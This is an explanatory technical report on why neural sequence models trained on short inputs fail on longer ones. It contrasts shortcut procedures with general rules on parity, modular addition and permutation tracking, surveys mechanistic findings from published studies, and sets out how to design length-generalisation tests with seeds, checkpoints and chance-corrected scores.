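# Shortcut learning and failure on longer inputs in models trained on short sequences

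## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Length generalisation is the ability of a trained model to give correct answers on inputs longer than any it was trained on. Neural networks often lack it. A network can solve every short problem and then fail on somewhat longer ones, because it learned a procedure that matches the correct one on short inputs but not on long ones. Researchers study this mostly on small artificial tasks, such as adding numbers or tracking whether a switch is on or off, where they know the correct procedure and can check every answer.

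Parity is among the simplest of these tasks. The model must determine whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The string 01101 contains three, so its parity is odd. Suppose a model learns the task from strings of at most 20 bits. One solution keeps a single running bit, which starts at 0 and flips at every 1. On 01101 the running bit goes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the final 1 means odd. Another solution counts the ones and looks up the count in a learned table that lists 0 as even, 1 as odd, and so on up to 20. Both solutions are right on every string of up to 20 bits, so testing their answers at those lengths can't distinguish them.

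On a string of 30 bits with 23 ones, the running bit flips 23 times and ends at 1, which is correct. The table has no trained entry for 23, so its answer is whatever the model's weights happen to produce.

The failure can set in gradually. If the model still counts exactly, the table works for any longer string with 20 ones or fewer. About 44 per cent of random 40-bit strings have more than 20 ones, so a model that guesses on those and gets half of them right will score about 78 per cent. At 60 bits, more than 99 per cent of random strings have more than 20 ones, and the score falls to about 50 per cent. Even within the training range, the highest counts have few examples, since only about one in a million random 20-bit strings is all ones. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, found signs that transformers trained on parity do count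 the ones, as in this example.

The running bit is a general rule, meaning a procedure that solves the task at every length. The table is a shortcut, meaning a procedure that fits the training data but differs from the general rule and fails when the data change. The training length is the length of the longest training input, here 20 bits. The length factor is the test length divided by the training length, which is 1.5 for the 30-bit string.

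*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) defines length generalisation strictly, as accurate processing of strings of any length after training on a finite sample of bounded length. Experiments can only test up to some finite length, so in practice a result comes with a length factor, the ratio of the tested length to the longest training length. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained models on sums of up to 40 digits, and the best one got more than 98 per cent of 100-digit sums right, a length factor of 2.5. Length generalisation differs from ordinary generalisation to new inputs of familiar lengths. More training strings of up to 20 bits, for example, would make the parity table more reliable but would not add an entry for 23. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds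 for Multi-Layer Transformers*, note that researchers have mostly studied the two kinds of generalisation separately.

The obvious remedy is to train on long inputs, but these are often scarce. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes collecting about 21 million documents to extend a language model to inputs of a million tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads, such as a word, part of a word or a single digit. The main mathematics sources supplied two documents in the 128,000-token length group and none in the longer groups.

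Training on long inputs also costs more. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a separate late stage of training that widened the model's input window from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small classifiers to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much for similar results, so the team trained on short inputs. Existing classifier designs then did badly on long inputs, and the team had to develop new designs.

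### Models, data and training runs

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs match a set of examples. Those examples come from a random process called the training distribution. A test is in-distribution if its inputs come from the same process and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. For the parity model, new strings of 15 bits are in-distribution and strings of 30 bits are out-of-distribution.

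Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel through a fixed stack of layers, so a single pass uses the same number of layers for ten tokens as for ten thousand. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. A weighted average does not depend on the order of its inputs, so most transformers also use a position encoding, which marks where each token is. Some encodings attach a vector to each position number, and others adjust attention according to the distance between two tokens. Either kind can leave a gap similar to the one in the parity table, because a model trained on 20-token sequences never encounters position 30 or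 a distance of 25 during training.

A recurrent model reads its input one token at a time and carries forward a state of fixed size. If *x*ₜ is the token at step *t* and *h*ₜ is the state after it, the model computes *h*ₜ = *g*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), with the same function *g* at every step. The running-bit solution to parity has this form, with a one-bit state that *g* flips when the token is 1. State-space models use a simpler update, which Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) write in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* as *h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ, where *A*ₜ and *B*ₜ are matrices that may depend on the token. The new state is a linear function of the old one, which lets hardware compute many steps in parallel. This linearity also limits what the model can compute, and the limits depend on the form of *A*ₜ.

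Transformers and recurrent models handle input length differently. A transformer can compute its answer from the whole input, whereas a recurrent model must update its state as each token arrives and rely on that state alone. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, argue that this pushes recurrent models towards learning a single reusable step, like the induction step in a mathematical proof. When they trained transformers on a simple running-sum task, learning all lengths together took about as many examples as training a separate model for each length, or more. Learning one length evidently helped the transformers little with another.

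A transformer can get around its fixed depth by writing out intermediate steps, called a scratchpad or chain of thought, before the answer. For the parity of 01101, the scratchpad could be the running parity after each bit, 0 1 0 0 1. The model can read back each value while it produces the next.

The procedure a model learns can also depend on the seed, the random number that sets a training run's starting weights and the order of its data. Zhou and colleagues trained ten models on the same sums in the same order, from different starting weights. All ten were perfect on new sums of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely, with the best close to perfect at 100 digits.

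In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of 16 distinct whole numbers, which the models learned to do perfectly. To see how the models differed internally, they removed the second attention layer from each one. Some models were unaffected, so they had been sorting with the first attention layer alone. Others failed completely. In one batch of 100 seeds, 26 models relied on both layers, and only those 26 could also sort longer lists.

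The reason is similar to the one for the parity table. The numbers come from a fixed range, so longer lists have more closely spaced values. Models that used one attention layer could not sort even short runs of consecutive numbers. Such runs are rare among 16 random draws and hardly affect the score, but closely spaced values become normal in longer lists. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of model to find the smallest number in a list, however, the models that used one attention layer did better on longer inputs, so the more elaborate procedure is not always safer.

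Training a model for more steps does not guarantee that it will handle longer inputs either. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that language models trained with a standard recipe performed best on inputs beyond their training length after roughly 12,000 to 28,000 steps, then got worse on them. The authors suspect that the models overfit to the length of their training inputs.

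### The tasks

Three families of tasks recur in this research. The first is arithmetic on numbers of many digits, where length means the number of digits. To add 57 and 68, a pupil adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 5, 6 and the carried 1 to get 125. Zhou and colleagues divide the work into finding the right pair of digits and adding them to the carry. The adding involves only a small set of cases, all of which appear in short sums. They locate the main difficulty in finding the pair, which requires exact positions in an ever longer string. The work grows faster with length in multiplication, because each digit of one number is multiplied by each digit of the other. Computing 57 × 68 = 3,876 takes four products of single digits, and multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400. The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of test items answered with every digit correct.

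The second family is parity and its generalisation, modular addition, which adds up a list of numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by some fixed number. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 with division by 5. The running remainder is 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, so the answer is 0. Parity is the same task with division by 2. Merrill and colleagues compare it to a light switch. A 1 flips the switch, a 0 leaves it alone, and the answer is whether the light is on at the end. Parity is a popular test case because the rule is simple, yet transformers have difficulty extending it to longer strings. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) uses it for that reason, as a task that is "mechanistically easy but practically hard".

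In permutation tracking, the third family, the model must give the final order of several objects after a series of rearrangements. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write a rearrangement of five objects as five digits, each giving the new position of the object in the corresponding place. Applied to ABCDE, the rearrangement 42315 moves the first object to fourth place and the fourth to first, which gives DBCAE. Applying 12534 next gives DBAEC. Applying the same two rearrangements in the opposite order gives EBDAC.

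The task is harder than parity because order matters. Parity depends only on the number of ones, whereas counting how often each rearrangement occurs is not enough to determine where the objects end up. The five-object version is called S5, after the mathematical name for the set of all rearrangements of five things. As Li and colleagues recount, David Barrington showed in 1986 that many other problems, including evaluating true-or-false expressions, can be rewritten as permutation tracking with five or more objects.

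Parity, modular addition and permutation tracking are examples of state tracking, which means keeping a state up to date while reading a sequence of changes to it. Following the pieces in a chess game or the variables in a computer program also requires state tracking.

### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut more broadly as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution and fails on data from elsewhere. Their best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on pasture but misses them on a beach because it relies on the grass. In a small demonstration, they trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those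 pictures: judging by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. The network learned location, so it passed a test on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes' positions changed. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule, just as nothing in strings of up to 20 bits favours the running bit over the table.

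*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses the second meaning, in which a shortcut is a computation that tracks a state correctly with far fewer layers than the input has steps. For example, a network can combine eight rearrangements in three rounds instead of applying them one after another. It combines them in pairs, then combines the four results in pairs, then combines the last two. A thousand rearrangements take ten rounds. The answer is exact because the grouping does not affect the result as long as the order stays the same.

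This report calls the second kind a computational shortcut to distinguish it from the first. A computational shortcut is therefore not necessarily wrong. In another example, attention can count the ones in a bit string in one layer, and if the next step correctly classified every possible count as odd or even, the method would work at any length. It becomes a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues when the model learns that step only for the counts covered in training. The next section shows how this happens.

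## How a model fits short data with the wrong procedure

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't update a running state token by token in a single pass over a long input. It has to learn another computation that gives the same answers. Liu and colleagues worked out what forms these computations can take for any task with a finite number of states, then trained transformers to see whether they learn them.

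### Replacing many steps with a few layers

Liu and colleagues describe each task as an automaton. It has a finite set of states *Q*, a finite set of input symbols, and a transition function δ, which gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol:

*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ)

*q*ₜ is the state after step *t*, and σₜ is the symbol read at that step. In parity, the states are even and odd. The model reads *T* symbols and must output the state after each one.

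A transformer with *T* layers could copy the recurrent solution by using one layer for each step. Formally, a computational shortcut is a solution whose depth grows more slowly than *T*. This definition includes impractical solutions, such as a two-layer network wide enough to memorise the answer to every possible input. There are about 10³⁰ bit strings of length 100, so such a network could not be built for inputs of that length. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts whose width grows no faster than a polynomial in *T*.

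"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every finite automaton has a shortcut, a network with depth of order log *T* that computes the automaton's states on an input of length *T*. Instead of updating the state one symbol at a time, the network treats each symbol as a function that takes any state to the next one. In parity, which tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, the symbol 1 means "flip" and the symbol 0 means "keep". The network can combine two neighbouring functions without the preceding state, since two flips make a keep whether the count so far was even or odd. It combines the functions in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, using one layer for each round, and applies the final function to the starting state. Storing a function takes only a list with one entry per state, so the network can stay narrow.

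Some tasks, such as parity, need even less depth, with only one layer required. At position *t*, attention averages the *t* bits read so far, which gives the fraction that are ones. The position and the fraction together determine the count. For 01101, a fraction of 0.6 at position 5 means three ones. The small network after attention then converts the count into odd or even. This computation never finds the parity of an earlier part of the string and builds on it.

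Some harder tasks, such as tracking rearrangements of three objects, can be reduced to counting. If the three objects label the corners of a cardboard triangle, every rearrangement is a rotation by some number of thirds of a turn, possibly combined with turning the triangle over. When the triangle is face down, rotations count in the opposite direction. Suppose the sequence is: rotate, turn over, rotate, rotate, turn over, rotate. One layer counts how often the triangle has turned over before each step and looks up whether that number is odd or even. Another layer adds up the rotations, subtracting those where the number is odd, and gets 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Since the triangle has also turned over twice, it is back where it started. Both layers perform the same operations regardless of the sequence's length.

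Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that a large class of automata, called solvable, can be broken down in a similar way into two kinds of block. One is a counter that keeps only a remainder, like those for the triangle, and the other is a memory unit that holds the last value written to it. Each block can read the outputs of the blocks before it. Liu and colleagues compare the theorem to the factorisation of whole numbers into primes. A single transformer layer can simulate either kind of block. It spreads attention evenly over the input to simulate a counter, and focuses on the most recent write to simulate a memory unit. The number of layers therefore depends on the number of states in the automaton and not on the length of the input.

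The group S5, which consists of the permutations of five objects, is not solvable, and whether tracking it has a fixed-depth solution depends on an open problem about circuits. TC0 is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with gates that check whether enough of their inputs are 1. NC1 allows only two-input gates but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. In both classes, the number of gates may grow only polynomially. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can track S5 at every length unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class. Their proof assumes that the transformer's numbers have a precision of order log *T*, where *T* is the input length. Complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ but have not proved it. An AI system proved an algebraic separation in November 2026, but Computational Complexity's *VP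 ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the method does not extend to separating traditional complexity classes.

Parity and S5 tracking are therefore hard for different reasons. A fixed stack of layers will eventually be too shallow for S5, whatever the model learns. One layer could be enough for parity at every length, but turning the count of 1s into an answer is difficult. An ordinary network has no built-in periodic function, so it has to store the answer for each count separately, and a network built for 20 bits stores answers only for counts up to 20. This is the only part of the fixed-depth construction that needs more neurons as the input gets longer. A network that can use a periodic function doesn't need the extra neurons. For example, the cosine of π times the count is 1 for every even count and −1 for every odd one.

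### What happens outside the training range

The theorems prove only that these solutions exist, so Liu and colleagues tested whether training finds them. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of length 100. Training used at most a million sequences, far too few for memorising whole inputs to help. On every automaton, including S5, the best of 20 runs got more than 99 per cent right on new sequences from the same distribution. The S5 result is consistent with the theorem because seven rounds of pairing are enough to combine 100 rearrangements. Tasks in which order matters generally needed deeper networks, as the theory predicts.

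Training was unstable, and in some runs accuracy fell as training went on. The reported results are the best of 20 runs, so they show that training can find a shortcut, but not that it usually does. They also don't show which shortcut each model found. Liu and colleagues examined the attention heads in some models trained to follow a marker that moves left and right between two walls. Each head computes one set of attention weights. Some heads spread their attention evenly, and others picked out the last time the marker was at a wall. Both patterns appear in the theoretical solution to that task, but the team did not claim that the other models matched the theory.

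They then tested the parity models on strings from outside the training distribution. In training, each bit had an even chance of being a one. A million random 100-bit strings like this will probably not include a single one with 75 or more ones. Raising the chance of a one to 80 per cent leaves the length and the rule unchanged, but about nine strings in ten then have at least 75 ones. The transformers' accuracy fell as the proportion of ones moved away from a half, and it was poor for counts of ones that were rare in training. It also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. An LSTM, a widely used type of recurrent model, kept perfect accuracy on both tests.

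Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to how the transformer computes parity. It first counts the 1s, and the training data may cover only some of the possible counts. A recurrent model passes along the parity itself, which has only two values, and even short strings contain both. The team also steered transformers towards the step-by-step solution with a scratchpad and attention that favours recent tokens.

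A larger model does not avoid the problem. Anil and colleagues took four LaMDA models, which are Google language models already trained on general text, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on parity with strings of 10 to 21 bits. The models had 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters, or weights. In tests on strings of 3 to 40 bits, model size made little difference to accuracy on the longer strings.

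Longer strings have more tokens, new positions and higher counts of ones, all at the same time. Anil and colleagues isolated the effect of the count by fixing every string at 30 bits and varying only the number of ones. They trained models on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested them on strings with 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100 per cent within the training range but on average no better than guessing outside it, an even sharper failure than in the ordinary length test.

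When a string had far more ones than zeros, or far fewer, the model tended to give the same answer regardless of the exact count. A constant answer of "odd" is right for 23 ones but wrong for 24, so accuracy swung between nearly 100 per cent and zero from one count to the next. A model that tracked parity by flipping a bit at each one should not fail in this way, since all the strings had the same length and followed the same rule.

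Anil and colleagues found a similar tendency to work in parallel on a second task, variable assignment. The model reads a short program that sets true-or-false variables, often from the values of earlier ones, and must give the value of the last variable. In one version, nearly every line depends on the line before. They trained the four models on programs of 3 to 8 lines and tested them on programs of up to 19. Accuracy was almost perfect at the training lengths but fell rapidly beyond them, and larger models again did little better.

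Another version had more varied programs, in which some lines do not affect the answer or can run in parallel. A program might have 25 lines but only four that the final value depends on, each using the result of the one before. A network that in each round computes every variable whose inputs are already available would need only four rounds, whereas a computer would normally run all 25 lines in order. After training on programs of up to 16 lines, a 255-million-parameter model did well on longer programs if the chain of dependent lines was no longer than in training. For this model, the length of that chain predicted success better than the number of lines did.

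These failures did not show up in the score at the training lengths. In the parity experiments, changing the learning rate (the size of each training update) or the batch size (the number of examples per update) barely affected the final results at the training lengths but had a large effect on accuracy at other lengths.

### Two mechanisms inside trained models

A model's errors show that it is not following the general rule, but they give only indirect evidence of what it does instead. Li and colleagues looked at the internal computation of transformers that track three or five objects as they are rearranged. The models had to give the current arrangement after every step. For each number of objects, the researchers generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, kept a tenth for analysis and trained on the rest. Most of their models started from Pythia-160M, a small language model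 already trained on text.

Li and colleagues used probing and patching. In probing, they trained a simple classifier to predict the arrangement, or some property of it, from the values inside a given layer. In patching, they took two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement, ran the model on one, and replaced some of its internal values with those from its run on the other. If the answer changed to match the other sequence, the model was still using the information in the replaced values.

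The researchers compared the results with what several possible procedures would produce. They found no sign of step-by-step tracking, which would complete one more rearrangement in each layer, or of a fully parallel solution, which would finish in a fixed number of layers. All the evidence pointed to two other mechanisms.

One procedure is the pairwise combination described above, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm. After layer *l*, each position holds the combined effect of the latest 2ˡ rearrangements. The next layer combines this with the result stored 2ˡ positions earlier, which doubles the number of rearrangements covered. After seven layers, a position covers 128 rearrangements, enough for every training sequence.

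The other mechanism first uses parity to narrow down the answer. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and the number of swaps for a given rearrangement is either always odd or always even. The rearrangement 42315 takes one swap, so it is odd, and 12534 takes two, so it is even. A model can find the parity of the final arrangement by counting the odd rearrangements in the sequence, as it would count the ones in a bit string. This rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements of five objects. The model then combines information in pairs to find the correct one among the remaining 60.

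In models of the second type, Li and colleagues found attention heads that attended almost exclusively to odd rearrangements. The classifier could also recover the parity from early layers, before the full arrangement was available. Their tests found patterns that each mechanism should produce, but another mechanism could in principle produce them too.

Both types of model were perfectly accurate up to a length near the training length of 100, and then accuracy dropped steeply. To compare them, Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98 per cent. In models that combined rearrangements in pairs from the start, accuracy on the full arrangement and on its parity fell below this threshold at the same length. In models that found parity first, accuracy on the full arrangement fell at a shorter length, and over a range of longer sequences the model could still get the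 parity right. The parity-first models generally did worse on long sequences.

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained five models on sequences whose length grew in stages from 10 to 25, 50 and 100. All five performed perfectly at length 25. The two that combined rearrangements in pairs could then extend their solution to length 50, but the three that relied on parity could not.

Pairwise combination is correct at any length if the network has enough layers, so the drop near 100 needs explaining. The model may not have learned an eighth round of doubling, because seven rounds cover a stretch of 128 and no training sequence requires a longer one. Li and colleagues did not test this, but their results show that even a model with a sound method may have learned to carry it out only at the lengths in its training data.

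The order of the training examples alone could determine which mechanism a model learned. Models based on GPT-2, an earlier language model design, learned each mechanism about equally often. Pythia models usually learned pairwise combination if they had first trained on text, and the parity mechanism if they had not. The number of parameters had little effect. Li and colleagues could also make models more likely to learn the parity mechanism by training them to predict parity before the main task.

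### Separate solutions for separate lengths

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their idea that recurrent models tend to learn one reusable step by measuring how much a model's solutions for different lengths have in common. They looked for the smallest number of training examples a model needed to solve new examples of the same lengths. For each number, they trained up to 15 models with different seeds and learning rates, and counted the task as learned if at least one succeeded. The study took more than 200,000 training runs.

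The differences were very large for parity. The table gives the number of training strings each model needed when string lengths ranged from 2 bits to the stated maximum.

| Training signal | Model | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 bits | Up to 20 bits | Up to 30 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Transformer | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| Final answer only | LSTM | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
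| Running parity after each bit | Transformer | 27 | 313 | about 2,000 | about 11,700 |
| Running parity after each bit | LSTM | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The transformer needed more than half of the 60 possible strings of 2 to 5 bits when it was given only final answers. The LSTM needed as few as two strings when it was given the running parity, because a long string contains many examples of the same one-step rule. Longer strings contain more of these examples, but they did not make the task easier for the transformer.

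Ebrahimi and colleagues measured sharing directly. They added up the examples needed by separate models, each trained on a single length, and divided the total by the number one model needed to learn all the lengths together. Suppose that each of nine lengths takes 100 examples on its own, for a total of 900. If one model learns all nine from 100 examples, the sharing factor is 9. If it needs 900, the factor is 1, and learning one length has not helped with the others. A factor below 1 means that learning the lengths together takes more examples than learning them separately.

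On addition modulo 5, where transformers shared so little between lengths, their factor fell to 0.28 when they wrote out the running remainders after reading the whole list, meaning that learning all the lengths together took about 3.6 times as many examples as learning them separately. Yet transformers needed the fewest examples with this format. The recurrent models had factors well above 1 when they trained on final answers or on the running remainder after each number. The same pattern appeared in S5 tracking.

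The sharing factor also correlated with success on longer inputs. On sequences twice as long as any in training, transformers scored close to chance in every setting. Recurrent models trained to predict the running remainder were perfect or nearly perfect for divisors up to 20.

However, when the recurrent models had to write all the running remainders after reading the whole list, they shared little between lengths and failed on longer lists. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to memory, since the model must recall the entire list from a fixed-size state before it can write the steps. The task then tests how much the state can store as well as whether the model has learned the update.

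These experiments used small models and artificial tasks, so the exact numbers may not carry over to large language models. They still show that a model without a rule shared across lengths can need far more data to cover more lengths. This weakens the case for relying on shortcuts, even when the training data cover every length the model will process.

### Untrained positions and diluted attention

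A model can also fail on long inputs for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. For example, long inputs use position encodings that did not occur in training, which could make even a sound procedure fail.

Liu and colleagues tested this by randomly shifting the position numbers during training. A short string might start at position 50, so training covered every position that the longer strings would use. This improved accuracy on longer strings but did not make it perfect, and removing the position encoding had a similar effect. Anil and colleagues studied models that wrote out scratchpads. They added filler tokens so that short and long problems had the same total length and the relevant bits were at distances seen in training. This also helped, but large errors remained. Untrained positions therefore explain only part of the problem in both studies.

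Attention also changes with length. It gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, so every extra token takes some weight from the rest. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points higher than the others, which all have the same score. Its weight is then *e*⁵, or about 148, times that of any other token. It receives about 91 per cent of the weight among 16 tokens, but less than 1 per cent among 16,384 tokens with the same scores.

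As attention distributes its weight over more tokens, its output gets closer to an average of the whole input, and such averages vary less from one input to another. In *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) prove that the variance of each number in the output falls towards zero as the input grows. They assume that the tokens are independent draws from a finite vocabulary and that the vectors being averaged have a mean of zero. Real text does not meet these conditions, so they also measured the effect in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta. With random tokens and no position encoding, the spread of the output halved each time the input length quadrupled. The spread also fell clearly with ordinary sentences.

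The layers after attention have learned to work with the larger spread found on short inputs. To see how much this matters, Li, Boduljak and Zhou used tasks in which token order is irrelevant, so that position encodings could not affect the results. In one task, the model had to find the item with the highest value in a set. They trained models with a single attention layer on up to 16 items and tested them on up to 16,384, averaging the results over 100 seeds.

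Accuracy was 99.6 per cent at 16 items, 99.2 at 32 and 98.4 at 64, but fell to 78 per cent at 1,024 and 21 per cent at 16,384. Layer normalisation, which rescales the output of attention to a standard mean and spread, raised accuracy at those last two lengths to 81 and 23 per cent. The small gain fits the team's finding that normalisation stabilises the overall spread of the output but does not stop each number in it from varying less.

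Performance declines much more slowly here than in parity and modular addition, where transformers were close to chance at twice the training length. At that length, the models that had to find the highest value had lost less than half a percentage point. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that diluted attention alone does not explain the sudden failures.

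The 30-bit experiment by Anil and colleagues provides stronger evidence because it kept the positions and the number of tokens the same. Untrained positions and extra tokens therefore can't explain why the model was perfectly accurate on inputs with 10 to 20 ones but performed at chance outside that range.

On longer strings, however, all three problems can occur together. A transformer that finds the count from an average has to distinguish smaller differences as the string grows. An extra 1 changes the average by 0.05 in a 20-bit string but by only 0.001 in a 1,000-bit string. The model also needs a reliable position value to turn the average back into a count. Even if it does both correctly, it still needs an entry in its table for that count.

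## Designing a test that tells a shortcut from the general rule

A model can score perfectly at the training lengths and still have any of these problems, and a low score on longer strings does not show which one caused it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that a shortcut shows up only on inputs where the pattern in the training data no longer matches the rule. A good test includes such inputs and also rules out guessing, lucky runs and selective reporting as reasons for a high score.

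### Setting up the test

The first step is to fix the test lengths, test items and scoring method before training. Someone who chooses them after seeing the results can easily pick a length that makes a favoured model look good. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, compared ordinary transformers with transformers that also pass a state from each token to the next. They trained both on parity strings of 3 to 40 bits and tested them at eight lengths from 32 to 256 bits. At each length, they tested every model on the same 1,024 strings, so no model could benefit from an easier sample.

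The test needs inputs of several lengths because models can fail at different points. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, compared an LSTM with attention, a recurrent network with a stack for memory, and the Neural GPU, all trained to add binary numbers of up to 20 bits. All three were perfect at 20 bits. At 25 bits the LSTM fell to 73 per cent, while the other two stayed perfect. The stack network fell to 88 per cent at 100 bits and got nothing right at 200 bits, where the Neural GPU was still perfect. A test at 25 bits alone would not have distinguished the stack network from the Neural GPU.

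Exact-match accuracy is the safest main score for the test, because partial credit can hide a failure. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if the whole output is right, including the token that ends it. In a version of S5 tracking with 512 rearrangements, Zhang and colleagues' best model got the final arrangement right 56 per cent of the time, but got 91 per cent of all steps right. The ordinary transformer scored 0.85 per cent on the final arrangement and 9 per cent over all steps. Most of that 9 per cent needs no length generalisation, because the first 32 steps, which make up 6 per cent of the sequence, were within the training length.

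Exact match has a drawback too, because it can make a modest decline in per-digit accuracy look like a collapse. A model that gets 95 per cent of digits right, independently of one another, will get only 13 per cent of 40-digit answers completely right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) therefore also record the loss on the worst token in each answer, which is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability and changes smoothly as the model changes.

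Scores also need a correction for guessing. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent for parity, 20 per cent for addition modulo 5 and 0.83 per cent for S5, which has 120 possible arrangements. If chance accuracy is *c* and measured accuracy is *a*, the corrected score is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The parity model from the first section that scored 78 per cent at 40 bits has a corrected score of 56 per cent.

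Chance can be too low a baseline, because a model can beat it without learning the general rule. Anil and colleagues trained a control model on variable-assignment programs whose lines they had shuffled, so that no step-by-step procedure could work. The control could still use loose correlations between a program's contents and its answer. On programs longer than those in training, it did about as well as the models trained on intact programs, so those models' above-chance scores were no evidence that they were following the program.

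### Seeds and checkpoints

A single training run is weak evidence about a method, as the ten addition models of Zhou and colleagues showed. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from hundreds of seeds on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes the scores formed two clusters, one low and one high, so few models scored near the average. They instead report the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent and the average score of those runs.

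The same problem can go unnoticed in a small study. One of Zhang and colleagues' models averaged 67 per cent on 256-bit parity over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 29 points. One perfect run and two runs at chance would produce almost exactly those figures. With so few runs, reporting every score is better.

The number of seeds needed depends on how rare success is. If 5 per cent of runs learn the general rule, the chance that three runs all fail to learn it is 0.95³, or 86 per cent. It takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

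A large search can make success look more typical than it is. Kaiser and Sutskever took each of their results from a search over 729 runs, of which usually only a few generalised to 2,000-bit numbers. Their result shows that the Neural GPU can learn to add numbers of that length, but a new run would probably fail to. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (Freivalds and Liepins, 2017) reports the stronger result that every trained model of its revised version had an error below 1 per cent on inputs 100 times longer than those in training.

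The choice of checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, can also distort a result. In one parity run by Zhang and colleagues, validation accuracy was 100 per cent at step 500, 48 per cent at step 600 and 100 per cent again at step 700. Anyone who tests every checkpoint on long inputs and reports the best one is using the test to select the model, so the score will be too high. Choosing the learning rate this way has the same effect. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes the practice in research on answering questions about images, where many teams tuned their methods on the only test set available. It argues that tuning on the test set is more dangerous here than in ordinary testing, because the settings that suit an out-of-distribution test are likely to differ greatly from those that suit the training data.

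One simple way to avoid this is to use the last checkpoint, as *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) does for its main results. Another is to use the checkpoint with the lowest loss on new inputs of the training lengths, as Zhang and colleagues do. They compared the two choices in a set of larger parity models and found the same accuracy in 74 of 80 cases.

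Neither choice is likely to select the checkpoint that does best on long inputs. When Anil and colleagues trained models on parity, models with roughly equal in-distribution loss differed widely in performance on longer strings, and those trained with larger learning rates did best. An architecture that fails at one setting may therefore succeed at another, and researchers cannot tell from the in-distribution loss which setting is better.

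*The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) proposes tuning for generalisation on a separate validation set of out-of-distribution inputs and keeping a harder set for the final test. For a model trained on 20-bit strings, one could choose the settings on 30-bit strings and report accuracy at 60 bits and above. The 30-bit score would not count as evidence of generalisation, because it was used to choose the settings. The paper also recommends selecting models by accuracy rather than loss, because the two do not always improve together on out-of-distribution inputs.

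### What a small error rate predicts

A model that follows the general rule may still make occasional mistakes, which accumulate on longer inputs. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, errors at different steps are independent, and one wrong step spoils the answer. The probability that all *n* steps are right is then *p*ⁿ. At 99.9 per cent per step, accuracy is about 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000. A model that follows the general rule could therefore score 37 per cent at a length factor of 10.

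This gives a baseline for judging a decline. A model with accuracy *a* at the training length should have accuracy *a*ᵏ at *k* times that length. For example, a model trained on 20 steps that gets 98 per cent at that length should get about 90 per cent at 100 steps. On a graph of accuracy against length, with accuracy on a logarithmic scale, this prediction is a straight line. A shortcut produces a line that is nearly flat up to about the training length and then drops.

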